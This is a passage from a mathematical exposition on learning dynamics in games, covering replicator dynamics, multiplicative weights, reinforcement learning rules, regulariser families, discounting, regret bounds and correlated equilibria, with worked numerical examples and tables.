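Only the terms of order $\eta$ affect the limit, so many rules lead to the replicator equation, including linear weights and imitation of peers with higher payoffs. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that in the imitation model described earlier, the average change in a large population is exactly an Euler step on the shares, with no correction of order $\eta^2$.

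John Cross's learning rule moves a player's strategy towards the action just played by a fraction equal to the payoff. It has the same average motion, but its actual path is random because the player's actions are random. Börgers and Sarin (1997) prove in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator dynamic in a continuous-time limit.

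To see why the randomness disappears, suppose each round lasts $\eta$ units of time and moves the strategy by $\eta$ times the original amount. A period of length $T$ then has $T/\eta$ rounds, each with a random deviation of about $\eta$. These deviations partly cancel, so their total is typically about $\sqrt{T/\eta}\times\eta = \sqrt{\eta T}$. This total goes to zero with $\eta$, but more slowly than the error of the deterministic update. When $\eta$ is 0.01, for example, $\sqrt\eta$ is 0.1.

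In the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin find that when the conditions for this result fail, the limit still includes the replicator dynamic but also includes a second effect, which they call probability matching.

Ido Erev and Alvin Roth's basic model of reinforcement learning, which economists have used to describe behaviour in experiments, has no explicit step size. Each action has a positive number called a propensity. After each round, the player adds the payoff received, assumed positive, to the propensity of the action just played. The probability of an action is its propensity divided by the total $Q$, without an exponential. If the player plays $a$ and receives $u_a$, the probability of $a$ rises by $(1-x_a)u_a/(Q+u_a)$. If the player plays $b$ instead, it falls by $x_a u_b/(Q+u_b)$. When $Q$ is large, the average change is about

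$$\frac{1}{Q}\,x_a(v_a-\bar v).$$

This is a small replicator step of size $1/Q$. The total $Q$ grows by the average payoff each round, so after $n$ rounds the step size is roughly $1/(n\bar v)$ if the average payoff has settled down. Counting round $n$ as $1/n$ units of time gives

$$\dot x_a = x_a\,\frac{v_a-\bar v}{\bar v}.$$

This is John Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamic, also called the adjusted replicator dynamic. *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning* finds that related equations govern the long-run behaviour of Erev and Roth's rule, and the adjusted dynamic itself is the relevant equation in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003). For a single player facing constant payoffs, dividing by $\bar v$ changes only the speed. In a game, each player's speed depends on their own average payoff, so the path can also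 change, as it can when players have different learning rates.

Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, found a similar overlap between reinforcement learning with some experimentation and stochastic fictitious play. In stochastic fictitious play, players form beliefs from their opponents' past actions and choose a best reply with some noise. Hopkins writes the average motion of both models as a perturbed replicator dynamic, and concludes that in many cases they will behave alike in the long run. So evidence that behaviour roughly follows the replicator equation can't establish which rule people are using. Separating the rules would require data on what the limit leaves out, such as the effect of large steps, the amount of randomness, or the information that players respond to.

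### Learning from sampled actions

So far, the multiplicative weights update has used the expected payoff vector against the opponents' mixed strategies. In most repeated games, a player sees only the actions that opponents take. In the A/B game, an opponent who mixes evenly produces the payoff vector $(2,\,0)$ in about half the rounds and $(0,\,1)$ in the rest. Their average is the expected vector $(1,\,1/2)$, so a player who uses the observed vectors takes the right Euler step on the scores on average, with some noise.

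A player who sees only the payoff of the action taken has to estimate the rest of the payoff vector. If the player draws action $a$ with probability $x_a$ and receives $u$, the standard estimate is $u/x_a$ for that action and zero for all others. Because the player draws $a$ only a fraction $x_a$ of the time, the estimate for $a$ averages $x_a\times v_a/x_a = v_a$, where $v_a$ is the action's true payoff. Exponential weights with estimates of this kind are the core of Exp3, an algorithm for this setting.

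With the shares $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$ and payoffs $(2,\,1,\,0)$ from before, the estimate is $(10,\,0,\,0)$, $(0,\,3.33,\,0)$ or $(0,\,0,\,0)$, depending on the action drawn. If $\eta = 0.5$ and the player draws the first action, that action's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.97 in one round. The first action's new probability averages 0.321 over the three draws, compared with 0.353 for a player who sees the full payoff vector. The estimated scores are right on average but the probabilities are not, because the softmax isn't linear. This bias is of order $\eta^2$ as long as the action's probability is large relative to $\eta$. As the probability approaches zero, the estimates become arbitrarily large. A common remedy is to choose an action uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds, so that every action keeps a minimum probability.

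If the same estimate is used in an Euler step on the shares, the factor $x_a$ in the replicator equation cancels the division by $x_a$, and the strategy moves a fraction $\eta u$ of the remaining distance towards the action just played. This simpler update is the Cross rule. The derivation explains how the Cross rule can have the replicator dynamic as its limit even though the player never estimates the payoffs of other actions.

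### Fixed and shrinking steps

Stochastic approximation is the theory of processes of the form

$$x(n+1) = x(n) + \eta_n\big(F(x(n)) + \text{noise} + \text{bias}\big),$$

where $F$ is the right-hand side of a differential equation, here the replicator equation, and the noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far. For exponential weights with known payoff vectors there is no noise, and Krichene and colleagues show that the bias is at most of order $\eta_n$.

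If the step size is fixed, the process stays close to the differential equation for a limited time, with high probability. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, prove this for finite populations of $N$ individuals. One individual at a time reviews its strategy, so each change alters a share by $1/N$, which takes the place of $\eta$. Over a fixed period, once $N$ is large enough, the probability that any share strays from the deterministic path by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

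$$2m\,e^{-c\varepsilon^2 N},$$

where $m$ is the number of shares that can vary independently and $c$ is a positive constant.

Over an unlimited period, the same population can behave quite differently. In one of Benaïm and Weibull's examples, individuals who are dissatisfied with their payoff copy a randomly chosen member of the population. If the probability of being dissatisfied falls linearly as the payoff rises, the average motion is the replicator dynamic up to a speed factor. But copying can't bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more. If individuals may also abandon any strategy that some but not all of them use, the population eventually settles on a single strategy with probability one, even in a game where the replicator dynamic converges to a mixture. Settling may take an extremely long time, because the time the process spends near an attractor of the differential equation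 grows exponentially with $N$.

Shrinking steps allow conclusions about the long run. The usual conditions are that the step sizes $\eta_n$ go to zero, that their sum is infinite, and that the sum of their squares is finite. Because the sum is infinite, the steps cover unlimited time in the differential equation, so the process can't stall just because they get small. If the noise has bounded variance, the finite sum of squares makes the total noise from late rounds negligible. Steps of size $1/n$ meet all three conditions.

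Under these conditions, if we restart the differential equation from the process's current position, the two stay close for any fixed length of time, and ever closer the later we restart. The process may still drift away from the solution that began at its original starting point, but early errors don't affect later comparisons, because each one starts from the current position. Krichene and colleagues use results by Michel Benaïm to draw conclusions about the limit from this property. The process can only settle on a set in which we can get from any point to any other by following the differential equation and making arbitrarily small jumps. If some function always decreases along solutions that are not at rest, this rules out many possibilities, because small jumps can't undo a lasting decrease.

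Congestion games, such as drivers choosing routes through a road network, have a function of this kind. Krichene and colleagues prove that exponential weights converge to the set of Nash equilibria in these games for large populations of players who all use the same shrinking steps. In their simulations, where the step size in round $n$ is $20/(10+n)$, the strategies may oscillate at first, while the steps are large, and then settle down. They left open whether convergence also holds when players have different sequences of step sizes.

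Shrinking steps also change the score to $\sum_n \eta_n v_a(n)$, which gives later payoffs less weight than earlier ones. Learning slows down too, so that with steps of size $1/n$, a million rounds cover only about 14 units of time in the replicator dynamic.

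## What changes if another rule replaces the softmax?

The softmax maximises expected score minus a particular regulariser, the negative of the Shannon entropy. If we keep the scores but put another convex function $h$ in its place, we get a whole family of learning rules:

$$\dot y = v, \qquad x = \arg\max_{x'}\Big\{\sum_a x'_a y_a - h(x')\Big\}.$$

Computer scientists call this scheme follow the regularised leader, or dual averaging. *A Continuous-Time Approach to Online Optimization* (Kwon and Mertikopoulos, 2014) studies it for one player who faces an arbitrary stream of payoffs, and proves that the player's average regret vanishes for every continuous, strictly convex regulariser $h$.

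Some regularisers produce the same choice probabilities as adding random noise to the scores. If a player adds independent Gumbel noise to each score and picks the action with the highest total, the choice probabilities are those of the softmax. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed that noise from any distribution with a smooth, strictly positive density also corresponds to some regulariser.

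### The equation for a general regulariser

Suppose that $h$ is a sum of identical terms, $h(x) = \sum_a \theta(x_a)$. As long as every action has positive probability, the condition for a maximum is that $y_a - \theta'(x_a)$ is the same for all actions. Call this common value $\lambda$. Differentiating with respect to time gives $v_a - \theta''(x_a)\,\dot x_a = \dot\lambda$, and since the changes in the probabilities must sum to zero, we can solve for $\dot\lambda$. The result is

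$$\dot x_a = \frac{1}{\theta''(x_a)}\Big(v_a - \sum_b w_b v_b\Big), \qquad w_b = \frac{1/\theta''(x_b)}{\sum_c 1/\theta''(x_c)}.$$

For entropy, $\theta(x) = x\log x$ and $1/\theta''(x) = x$, so this is the replicator equation. Other regularisers also give dynamics that depend on the difference between each action's payoff and a weighted average, but the weights are generally not the player's probabilities. An action can therefore gain probability even when its payoff is below the player's expected payoff.

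### The projection dynamic

The squared Euclidean penalty, $h(x) = \tfrac12\sum_a x_a^2$, is the simplest alternative. Completing the square shows that the player now chooses the mixed strategy closest to the score vector in ordinary distance. Here $\theta'' = 1$, so all weights are equal:

$$\dot x_a = v_a - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} v_b,$$

where the sum covers the $m$ actions currently in use. The economist Daniel Friedman introduced this projection dynamic as a model of evolution in populations. It lacks the factor $x_a$ that slows the replicator dynamic near the boundary, where some action has probability zero.

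In the earlier worked example, the shares start at $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$ and the payoffs are always $(2,\,1,\,0)$. Under the projection dynamic, the shares move in straight lines. The third action loses one unit of probability per unit of time and disappears at $t = 0.5$. The other two then have an average payoff of 1.5, and the second disappears at $t = 1.1$.

| Time | Projection dynamic | Replicator dynamic |
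|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.353, 0.322, 0.325) |
| 1.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.563, 0.281, 0.156) |

### Steep and non-steep regularisers

A regulariser is steep if its slope becomes infinite at the boundary. Entropy is steep because $\theta'(x) = \log x + 1$ goes to $-\infty$ as $x$ goes to zero. Moving a tiny amount of probability to an unused action therefore lowers the penalty at an unlimited rate, which outweighs any finite difference in scores. As a result, the best choice always includes every action. The squared penalty has a finite slope at zero, so a large enough score difference makes it best to drop an action.

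An action that a player has dropped can also come back. With two actions and a score difference $z = y_1 - y_2$, the projection rule gives the first action probability $(1+z)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1. If the player starts from $z = 0$ and the first action earns 1 more per unit of time than the second, the first action's probability reaches 1 after one unit, but $z$ keeps rising and reaches 5 after five units. If the payoffs then swap, $z$ takes another four units to fall back to 1, after which the second action is played again. A softmax player would start shifting probability back to the second action as soon as the payoffs swapped, when the first action's probability was 0.993.

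The probabilities alone can't predict this return, because the player's strategy is the same at $z = 1$ and at $z = 5$. With a steep regulariser, the probabilities determine all differences between scores, so the strategy follows a differential equation that doesn't involve the scores. For non-steep regularisers, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that the path satisfies the equation on any time interval where the set of actions in use stays constant. When that set changes, the path can have a kink. These changes can go on forever. In Matching Pennies, a two-player zero-sum game, projection paths reach the boundary infinitely often, whereas replicator paths never do.

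Steepness also matters for players who see only the payoff of the action they take. With a non-steep regulariser, such a player may assign some actions a probability of exactly zero and then stop getting information about them.

### The Tsallis family

A family of regularisers named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis connects the two dynamics:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{q(1-q)}\sum_a \big(x_a - x_a^q\big), \qquad q > 0.$$

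At $q = 1$ the formula is undefined, but its limit is the entropy penalty. At $q = 2$ it is the squared penalty up to a constant. Since $\theta''(x) = x^{q-2}$, the general equation becomes the $q$-replicator dynamic,

$$\dot x_a = x_a^{2-q}\Big(v_a - \frac{\sum_b x_b^{2-q}v_b}{\sum_b x_b^{2-q}}\Big).$$

The regulariser is steep exactly when $q \le 1$, so the replicator dynamic, which has $q = 1$, is the borderline case. Near zero, the share $x$ of an inferior action shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to $x^{2-q}$. The share therefore decays exponentially when $q = 1$, reaches zero in finite time when $q > 1$, and falls like a power of time when $q < 1$. As $q$ approaches 0, the equation approaches that of the logarithmic barrier, $h(x) = -\sum_a\log x_a$, which is infinite on the boundary.

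The next table shows how long it takes to abandon an action that always earns 1 less than the only alternative, starting from an even split.

| Regulariser | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 0.01% | Time to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty ($q = 2$) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Tsallis, $q = 1.5$ | 1.79 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Entropy ($q = 1$) | 4.60 | 9.21 | never |
| Tsallis, $q = 0.5$ | 18.0 | 198 | never |
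| Logarithmic barrier | 99.0 | 9,999 | never |

Multiplying a regulariser by a constant would multiply all the times in its row by the same constant, so the useful comparisons are within rows.

### What carries over from the replicator dynamic

An action is dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponents do. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that the probability of playing a dominated action tends to zero under every regulariser they consider, steep or not. This result depends only on the player's own rule, so it holds even if the opponents use different regularisers or do not learn at all.

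The speed at which a dominated action dies out depends on the regulariser. If one action always earns at least $\delta$ less than another, its score falls behind by at least $\delta t$, and its probability satisfies $\theta'(x_a(t)) \le c - \delta t$ for as long as it is positive, where $c$ depends on the starting point. For entropy, this gives exponential decay. When $\theta'(0)$ is finite, as with the squared penalty, the inequality eventually fails for every positive probability, so the action's probability reaches zero in finite time. One can also design a regulariser to produce a desired rate of extinction.

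For every rule in the family, if play converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium, and strict equilibria attract play that starts nearby. Play that converges to a strict equilibrium reaches it in finite time if the regulariser is non-steep.

By itself, the projection equation has solutions that stay at a dominated action forever, because it averages payoffs only over the actions in use. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's result on dominated actions applies to projection paths that come from accumulating scores. On such a path, the better action's score keeps rising even while its probability is zero, so the player eventually switches to it.

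### Discounting old payoffs

The score rule can change as well as the choice rule. Suppose a payoff received $s$ units of time ago counts only $e^{-Ts}$ as much as a current one, so that $\dot y_a = v_a - Ty_a$. With the softmax, this gives

$$\dot x_a = x_a\Big(v_a - \sum_b x_b v_b\Big) - T x_a\Big(\log x_a - \sum_b x_b\log x_b\Big).$$

*Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2013) analyses this equation and its counterparts for other steep regularisers. If payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, each score eventually stays within about $M/T$ of zero. Score differences can no longer grow without limit, so every action, even a dominated one, keeps some minimum probability. With $T = 0.5$, an action that always earns 1 less than the only alternative ends up with 12% probability.

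At a rest point, $y_a = v_a/T$, so each player's strategy is the softmax of current payoffs divided by $T$. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced such states under the name of quantal response equilibria. They approach Nash equilibria as $T$ goes to zero, but for larger $T$ the difference can be substantial. In the single-population A/B game, the rest points with every action in use solve $\log\frac{x_A}{1-x_A} = (3x_A - 1)/T$:

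| Discount rate $T$ | Stable share of A near B | Threshold | Stable share of A near A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 0.980 |
| 1 | none | none | 0.804 |

Once $T$ exceeds about 0.32, the state near B no longer exists. A population that starts with almost everyone playing B will then end up mostly playing A, even though universal B is a strict equilibrium.

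Discounting can also make play settle down where it otherwise wouldn't. In the zero-sum version of the A/B game, undiscounted softmax players circle the equilibrium at $(1/3,\,1/3)$. Discounted players with $T = 0.5$ spiral into a different point, where the first player chooses A with probability 0.47 and the second with probability 0.31.

Discounting hurts the player when payoffs are constant, because the 12% of play that goes to the worse action adds regret at a constant rate, without bound. Abdelraouf and Shamma show that discounting helps when payoffs oscillate. If the two actions earn $\sin t$ and $-\sin t$, the undiscounted score difference lags a quarter of a cycle behind the payoffs, and the player's gains and losses cancel out. With discounting at $T = 1$, the lag is an eighth of a cycle, and the player earns about 0.22 per unit of time on average.

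Abdelraouf and Shamma also study a player who keeps the undiscounted scores but adds a multiple of a moving average of recent payoffs, as a forecast of what comes next. They prove that this player's total payoff is at least as high as under the standard replicator dynamic, for any payoff stream and any length of time.

In discrete time, discounting keeps probabilities away from zero, so estimates based only on observed payoffs can't become arbitrarily large. Coucheney and colleagues use this property to design an algorithm for players who see only their own payoffs. In potential games, the algorithm brings players as close as desired to a strict equilibrium if the discount rate is small enough, even when observations are noisy and players update at different times.

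A negative $T$ gives old payoffs more weight than new ones. Once an action's lead in score exceeds the largest possible payoff difference divided by $|T|$, the lead keeps growing regardless of later payoffs. Every combination of pure actions therefore attracts nearby play, including combinations that are not equilibria.

### Nested logit for groups of similar actions

The softmax treats all actions alike, which is why painting the buses in two colours reduced the odds of taking the car from 1.65 to 0.82 in McFadden's example. The nested logit rule, which Moshe Ben-Akiva and McFadden developed in the 1970s, avoids much of this by choosing in stages. The commuter first decides between car and bus, and then between the two colours. With one level of groups, the score of a group $S$ is

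$$y_S = \mu_2\log\sum_{a\in S} e^{y_a/\mu_2}.$$

The player picks a group with probability proportional to $e^{y_S/\mu_1}$, then an action within it with probability proportional to $e^{y_a/\mu_2}$. The parameters $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 > 0$ control how random each choice is. If they are equal, the rule reduces to the softmax. With $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0.25$, the two colours together have a score of $-0.83$ instead of $-0.31$, and the odds of taking the car are 1.39. The odds return to 1.65 only as $\mu_2$ goes to zero.

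To find the corresponding dynamic, write the probability of an action in group $S$ as

$$\log x_a = \frac{y_S - y_{\text{all}}}{\mu_1} + \frac{y_a - y_S}{\mu_2},$$

where $y_{\text{all}} = \mu_1\log\sum_S e^{y_S/\mu_1}$. Differentiating a group's score gives the average payoff within the group, $\bar v_S$, and differentiating $y_{\text{all}}$ gives the overall average $\bar v$. Setting $\lambda_0 = 1/\mu_1$ and $\lambda_1 = 1/\mu_2 - 1/\mu_1$, we get the nested replicator dynamic:

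$$\dot x_a = x_a\big[\lambda_0(v_a - \bar v) + \lambda_1(v_a - \bar v_S)\big].$$

In their paper on nested choice, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm derive the same equation from imitation. With probability $\lambda_0$, an agent compares payoffs with a random member of the whole population, and with probability $\lambda_1$ with someone who uses a similar action. They also show that nested logit belongs to the general scheme, with the regulariser

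$$h(x) = \mu_2\sum_a x_a\log x_a + (\mu_1-\mu_2)\sum_S x_S\log x_S,$$

where $x_S$ is the total share of group $S$.

Under this dynamic, an action can have a higher payoff than another and still lose share relative to it. Suppose two bus lines and the car each have a third of commuters and give payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 respectively. With $\lambda_0 = 1/4$ and $\lambda_1 = 3/4$, the second bus line shrinks at a relative rate of 0.375 and the car at 0.25, because most bus users compare themselves with other bus users.

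Dominated actions still die out and strict equilibria remain stable, but the speed changes. If an action always earns at least $c$ less than a similar one, its share falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$, up to a constant factor. If the better action is in another group, the guaranteed rate is only $\lambda_0 c$, which is a quarter of $c$ in this example.

Nesting can also change which equilibrium a population reaches. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm simulate a game in which commuters choose between two bus lines and a car. Everyone driving is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone taking the second bus line. When commuters compare options mostly within their own mode of transport, many more starting points lead to everyone driving.

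## How much regret does a player using the dynamic incur?

A player who follows the replicator dynamic from an even mix of $n$ actions never has a regret above $\log n$, however long play lasts and whatever the opponents do. The proof takes one line. Dividing the replicator equation by $x_k$ and integrating from time 0 to time $T$ gives

$$\int_0^T \Big(v_k - \sum_b x_b v_b\Big)\,dt \;=\; \log\frac{x_k(T)}{x_k(0)}.$$

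The left side is the regret against always playing action $k$. Since $x_k(T)$ is at most 1, the regret is at most $-\log x_k(0)$, which equals $\log n$ if the player starts with equal probability on all $n$ actions. Hofbauer and colleagues prove the bound this way for any stream of payoffs, including one from opponents who react to the player.

In the worked example with payoffs $(2,\,1,\,0)$, the first action's share rises from 0.2 to 0.529 in one unit of time. The regret against that action is therefore $\log(0.529/0.2)$, or about 0.97. Always playing it would have earned 2, so the player earned about 1.03.

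The maximum regret against an action depends on the action's initial probability. If that probability is 0.001, the regret can reach $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. If it is zero, the player never tries the action and the regret can grow without limit.

Regret against the best fixed action is also never negative, so the replicator player's total payoff never exceeds that action's. This is because probabilities sum to one, so at any time at least one action has a share no smaller than its initial share, and the regret against that action is zero or positive. If all actions start with equal probability, the player's total payoff is never more than $\log n$ below that of the best fixed action.

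A learning rate $\eta$ divides the regret bound by $\eta$. With ten actions, the bound is 2.3 at a rate of 1 and 0.023 at a rate of 100. Kwon and Mertikopoulos point out that continuous time has no optimal regret bound, because a player can always make the bound smaller by raising $\eta$.

### Regret when play happens in rounds

For the multiplicative weights update with payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound after $T$ rounds is

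$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the continuous-time bound. The second is the cost of being unable to adjust during a round. To see this, compare the player with a replicator player who faces the same payoff vectors, each lasting one unit of time. Both have the same strategy at the start of every round, since their cumulative payoffs agree. During the round, the replicator player shifts towards the better actions, while the other player stays put and earns less. The difference is

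$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_a x_a e^{\eta v_a} - \sum_a x_a v_a \;\approx\; \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is again the variance of payoffs across actions. Payoffs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, which suggests a loss of at most $\eta/8$ per round. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, confirms that the exact difference never exceeds this. At an even split between two actions with payoffs 1 and 0 and $\eta = 0.1$, the replicator player earns 0.5125 in the round and the other player earns 0.5. A player who has almost settled on one action loses much less.

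This comparison follows Sorin's paper on exponential weights in continuous time. In the later survey, Sorin explains the argument by fitting $T$ rounds into $\sqrt T$ units of time, so each round lasts $1/\sqrt T$. The continuous-time regret and the discretisation error, averaged over the rounds, are then both of order $1/\sqrt T$.

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the two parts of the bound are as follows.

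| Learning rate | Continuous part | Discretisation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1,250 | 1,252 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 125 | 148 |
| 0.043 | 54 | 54 | 107 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 12.5 | 243 |

The bound is smallest when its two parts are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8\log n/T}$, where it is $\sqrt{(T\log n)/2}$. Here that is about 107 in total, or 0.011 per round, compared with a total of 2.3 for a continuous-time player with a rate of 1. The continuous-time player can use this high rate because there is no discretisation error to offset the gain.

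In discrete time, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{T\log n}$. Suppose each action pays 0 or 1 in every round according to its own fair coin. A player who must choose before seeing the coins earns $T/2$ on average, but the luckiest action will probably earn more. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, it earns about 77 more on average. A continuous-time player avoids this problem by seeing each payoff vector as it begins and responding while it lasts.

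The tuned rate requires knowing $T$ in advance. A player who doesn't know $T$ can multiply the cumulative payoffs by a rate that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. Unlike the shrinking steps discussed earlier, this rule gives all past payoffs equal weight. Kwon and Mertikopoulos's bound for it holds for every $T$ and is about $\sqrt 2$ times the bound for the tuned rate, or 152 in the example.

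These figures are for expected payoffs. If a player draws a single action each round, the luck of the draws changes the total payoff by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt T/2$, or 50 in the example.

### The same split for other regularisers

For a general regulariser $h$ and a fixed learning rate, Kwon and Mertikopoulos obtain

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{h_{\max}-h_{\min}}{\eta} + \frac{M^2}{2K}\,\eta T.$$

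$M$ bounds the size of the payoff vectors, and $K$ measures the curvature of the regulariser, so a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the scores moves the strategy by at most $\varepsilon/K$. A regulariser with a small range lowers the first term but raises the second, because it lets the strategy move more in response to payoffs.

For entropy, the range is $\log n$ and $K = 1$. Subtracting 1/2 from all payoffs leaves the strategy unchanged and makes $M = 1/2$, which gives the bound above. For the squared penalty, the range is less than 1/2 for any number of actions, so in continuous time its bound is smaller than entropy's. In discrete time its bound is larger, because payoff vectors are now measured by Euclidean length, which raises $M^2$ to $n/4$. Over 10,000 rounds, the tuned bound for the squared penalty is 150 with ten actions and about 1,580 with a thousand, compared with 107 and 186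 for entropy.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose every player in a game uses the replicator dynamic, or multiplicative weights with a suitable learning rate. Let $z$ be the average distribution of joint actions over the period. The players randomise independently at each moment, but $z$ can still be correlated because their strategies move together over time. In the A/B game, for example, if both players choose A for the first half and B for the second, $z$ puts half its weight on (A, A) and half on (B, B).

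A player's average regret against action $k$ is the payoff of $k$ against the others' play under $z$, minus the player's payoff under $z$. If this difference goes to zero or below for every player and every action, $z$ approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, also called the Hannan set. Players don't need to coordinate or know each other's payoffs, because each player's bound holds separately. If each player has ten actions and uses the tuned rate, then after 10,000 rounds no player could have gained more than 0.011 per round by playing one action throughout.

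This set can be large. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that it can even contain distributions in which players use only strictly dominated actions. In the paper's example, two players each get 1 if both choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each action also has a copy, A⁻ or B⁻, that counts as the original for coordination but always gives its user $\varepsilon$ less.

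Suppose both players choose A⁻ together half the time and B⁻ together the other half. Each earns $1-\varepsilon$. A player who switched to A throughout would avoid the penalty $\varepsilon$ but coordinate only half the time, earning 1/2. As long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2, neither player has any regret. This example shows that low regret doesn't guarantee that players stop using dominated actions, although the replicator dynamic does eliminate them.

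### The dynamic can miss the only correlated equilibrium

A correlated equilibrium satisfies a stricter condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium. In both, a mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each player which action to take. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation.

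Sorin illustrates the difference with rock–paper–scissors. If both players always make the same choice, and each choice comes up a third of the time, both earn zero. Any fixed action would also earn zero on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the other will play rock too, and would do better to play paper.

Internal regret measures, for each pair of actions $j$ and $k$, how much more the player would have earned by playing $k$ instead each time they played $j$. If every player's average internal regret vanishes, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but the replicator dynamic doesn't guarantee this.

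The proof is a counterexample by Viossat (2007), in *The replicator dynamics does not lead to correlated equilibria*, who adds a fourth strategy to a version of rock–paper–scissors in which losing costs more than winning pays. One game in Viossat's family has these payoffs for the row player:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.01 |
| Paper | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | −0.01 |
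| Scissors | −1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fourth | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, the fourth strategy earns exactly 0.01 more than an even mix of the other three. The only correlated equilibrium is for both players to always use the fourth strategy. If a mediator sometimes recommended each player one of the first three strategies, the recommendations on those occasions would have to form a correlated equilibrium of the three-strategy game. Viossat proves that the only such equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly and independently. But against an even mix, a player gains 0.01 by switching to the fourth strategy.

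In the single-population replicator dynamic, the relative shares of rock, paper and scissors instead spiral away from the even mix, because losses exceed wins. The population moves through states where nearly everyone plays rock, then paper, then scissors. Most encounters in these states are ties, so the average payoff is close to zero, well above the fourth strategy's −0.19. If 10% of the population starts with the fourth strategy and the rest splits 8:1:1 among the other three, the fourth strategy's share falls steadily towards zero. The correlated equilibrium uses only that strategy, so the time average of play doesn't approach the equilibrium either.

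This is compatible with the regret bound. By the formula at the start of this section, the regret against the fourth strategy is the logarithm of the ratio of its current share to its initial share, and this regret goes to $-\infty$. Always playing the fourth strategy would therefore have earned less than the population did, by a margin that grows without bound.

Viossat, in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*, shows that the same thing can happen when the payoffs are changed slightly, and under best-response dynamics and many other evolutionary models. But it can't happen under the replicator dynamic in games with two strategies per player, or in symmetric games with three strategies.

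Players can achieve low internal regret by combining several copies of a rule with low ordinary regret. Sorin's survey describes the construction. A player with $n$ actions runs $n$ copies of, say, multiplicative weights, and in each round copy $k$ proposes a mixed strategy $q(k)$. The player then finds a mixed strategy $p$ that satisfies

$$p_a = \sum_k p_k\, q_a(k) \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

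Drawing an action from $p$ is then equivalent to drawing a copy from $p$ and following its proposal. After the round, copy $k$ receives the payoff vector multiplied by $p_k$, so its regret covers the occasions when the player chooses action $k$. Because this regret is low, the player would gain little by replacing $k$ with any other action on those occasions.

### Low regret and high payoffs

A player can have low regret and still receive a low payoff if every fixed action does badly. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) compare the replicator dynamic with three learning dynamics that lack its constant regret bound. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, players shift probability towards actions whose payoffs exceed their current average payoff. Under the Smith dynamic, they shift probability from each action directly to those with higher payoffs. Under the target projection dynamic, they add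 the current payoffs to their probabilities and move towards the mixed strategy nearest to the result. The table gives long-run average payoffs for two payoff streams.

| Dynamic | Payoffs $(\sin t,\; 0.5)$ | Payoffs $(\sin t,\; -\sin t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | 0.374 | 0.18 |
| Smith | 0.453 | 0.33 |
| Target projection | 0.467 | 0.18 |

The two-sided bound explains the first row. A replicator player's total stays within a constant of the best fixed action's total, so the two totals have the same long-run average. This helps in the first stream, where the second action is a good permanent choice. In the second stream, both fixed actions average zero, so the replicator player does too. The other dynamics respond mainly to current payoffs and can profit from the alternation.

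A low-regret player doesn't have to give up these gains. Abdelraouf and Shamma prove that adding a forecast based on recent payoffs never lowers a replicator player's total payoff. The reason is easiest to see for a player who could add the current payoff vector $v$ to the scores. Moving the scores in the direction of $v$ changes the expected payoff at a rate proportional to $v^\top(\mathrm{diag}(x)-xx^\top)v$, which is the variance of payoffs across actions and so can't be negative. The proof is harder for a forecast based on past payoffs. They suppose that an adversary chooses the payoff stream to make the forecast as harmful as possible, and show that the smallest possible gain is zero.

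### An opponent who plans ahead

An opponent who knows the learning rule can choose actions for their effect on the learner's later play. In zero-sum games, the regret bound limits how much this can achieve. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, study a planner who faces a replicator learner with $n$ actions and an even starting mix. The learner's total payoff is

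$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_a e^{\eta V_a(T)}\Big),$$

where $V_a(T)$ is the cumulative payoff of action $a$. This depends on how long the planner spends on each action, but the order is irrelevant. The planner can therefore do no better than to play one constant mixed strategy, which a convex optimisation finds efficiently.

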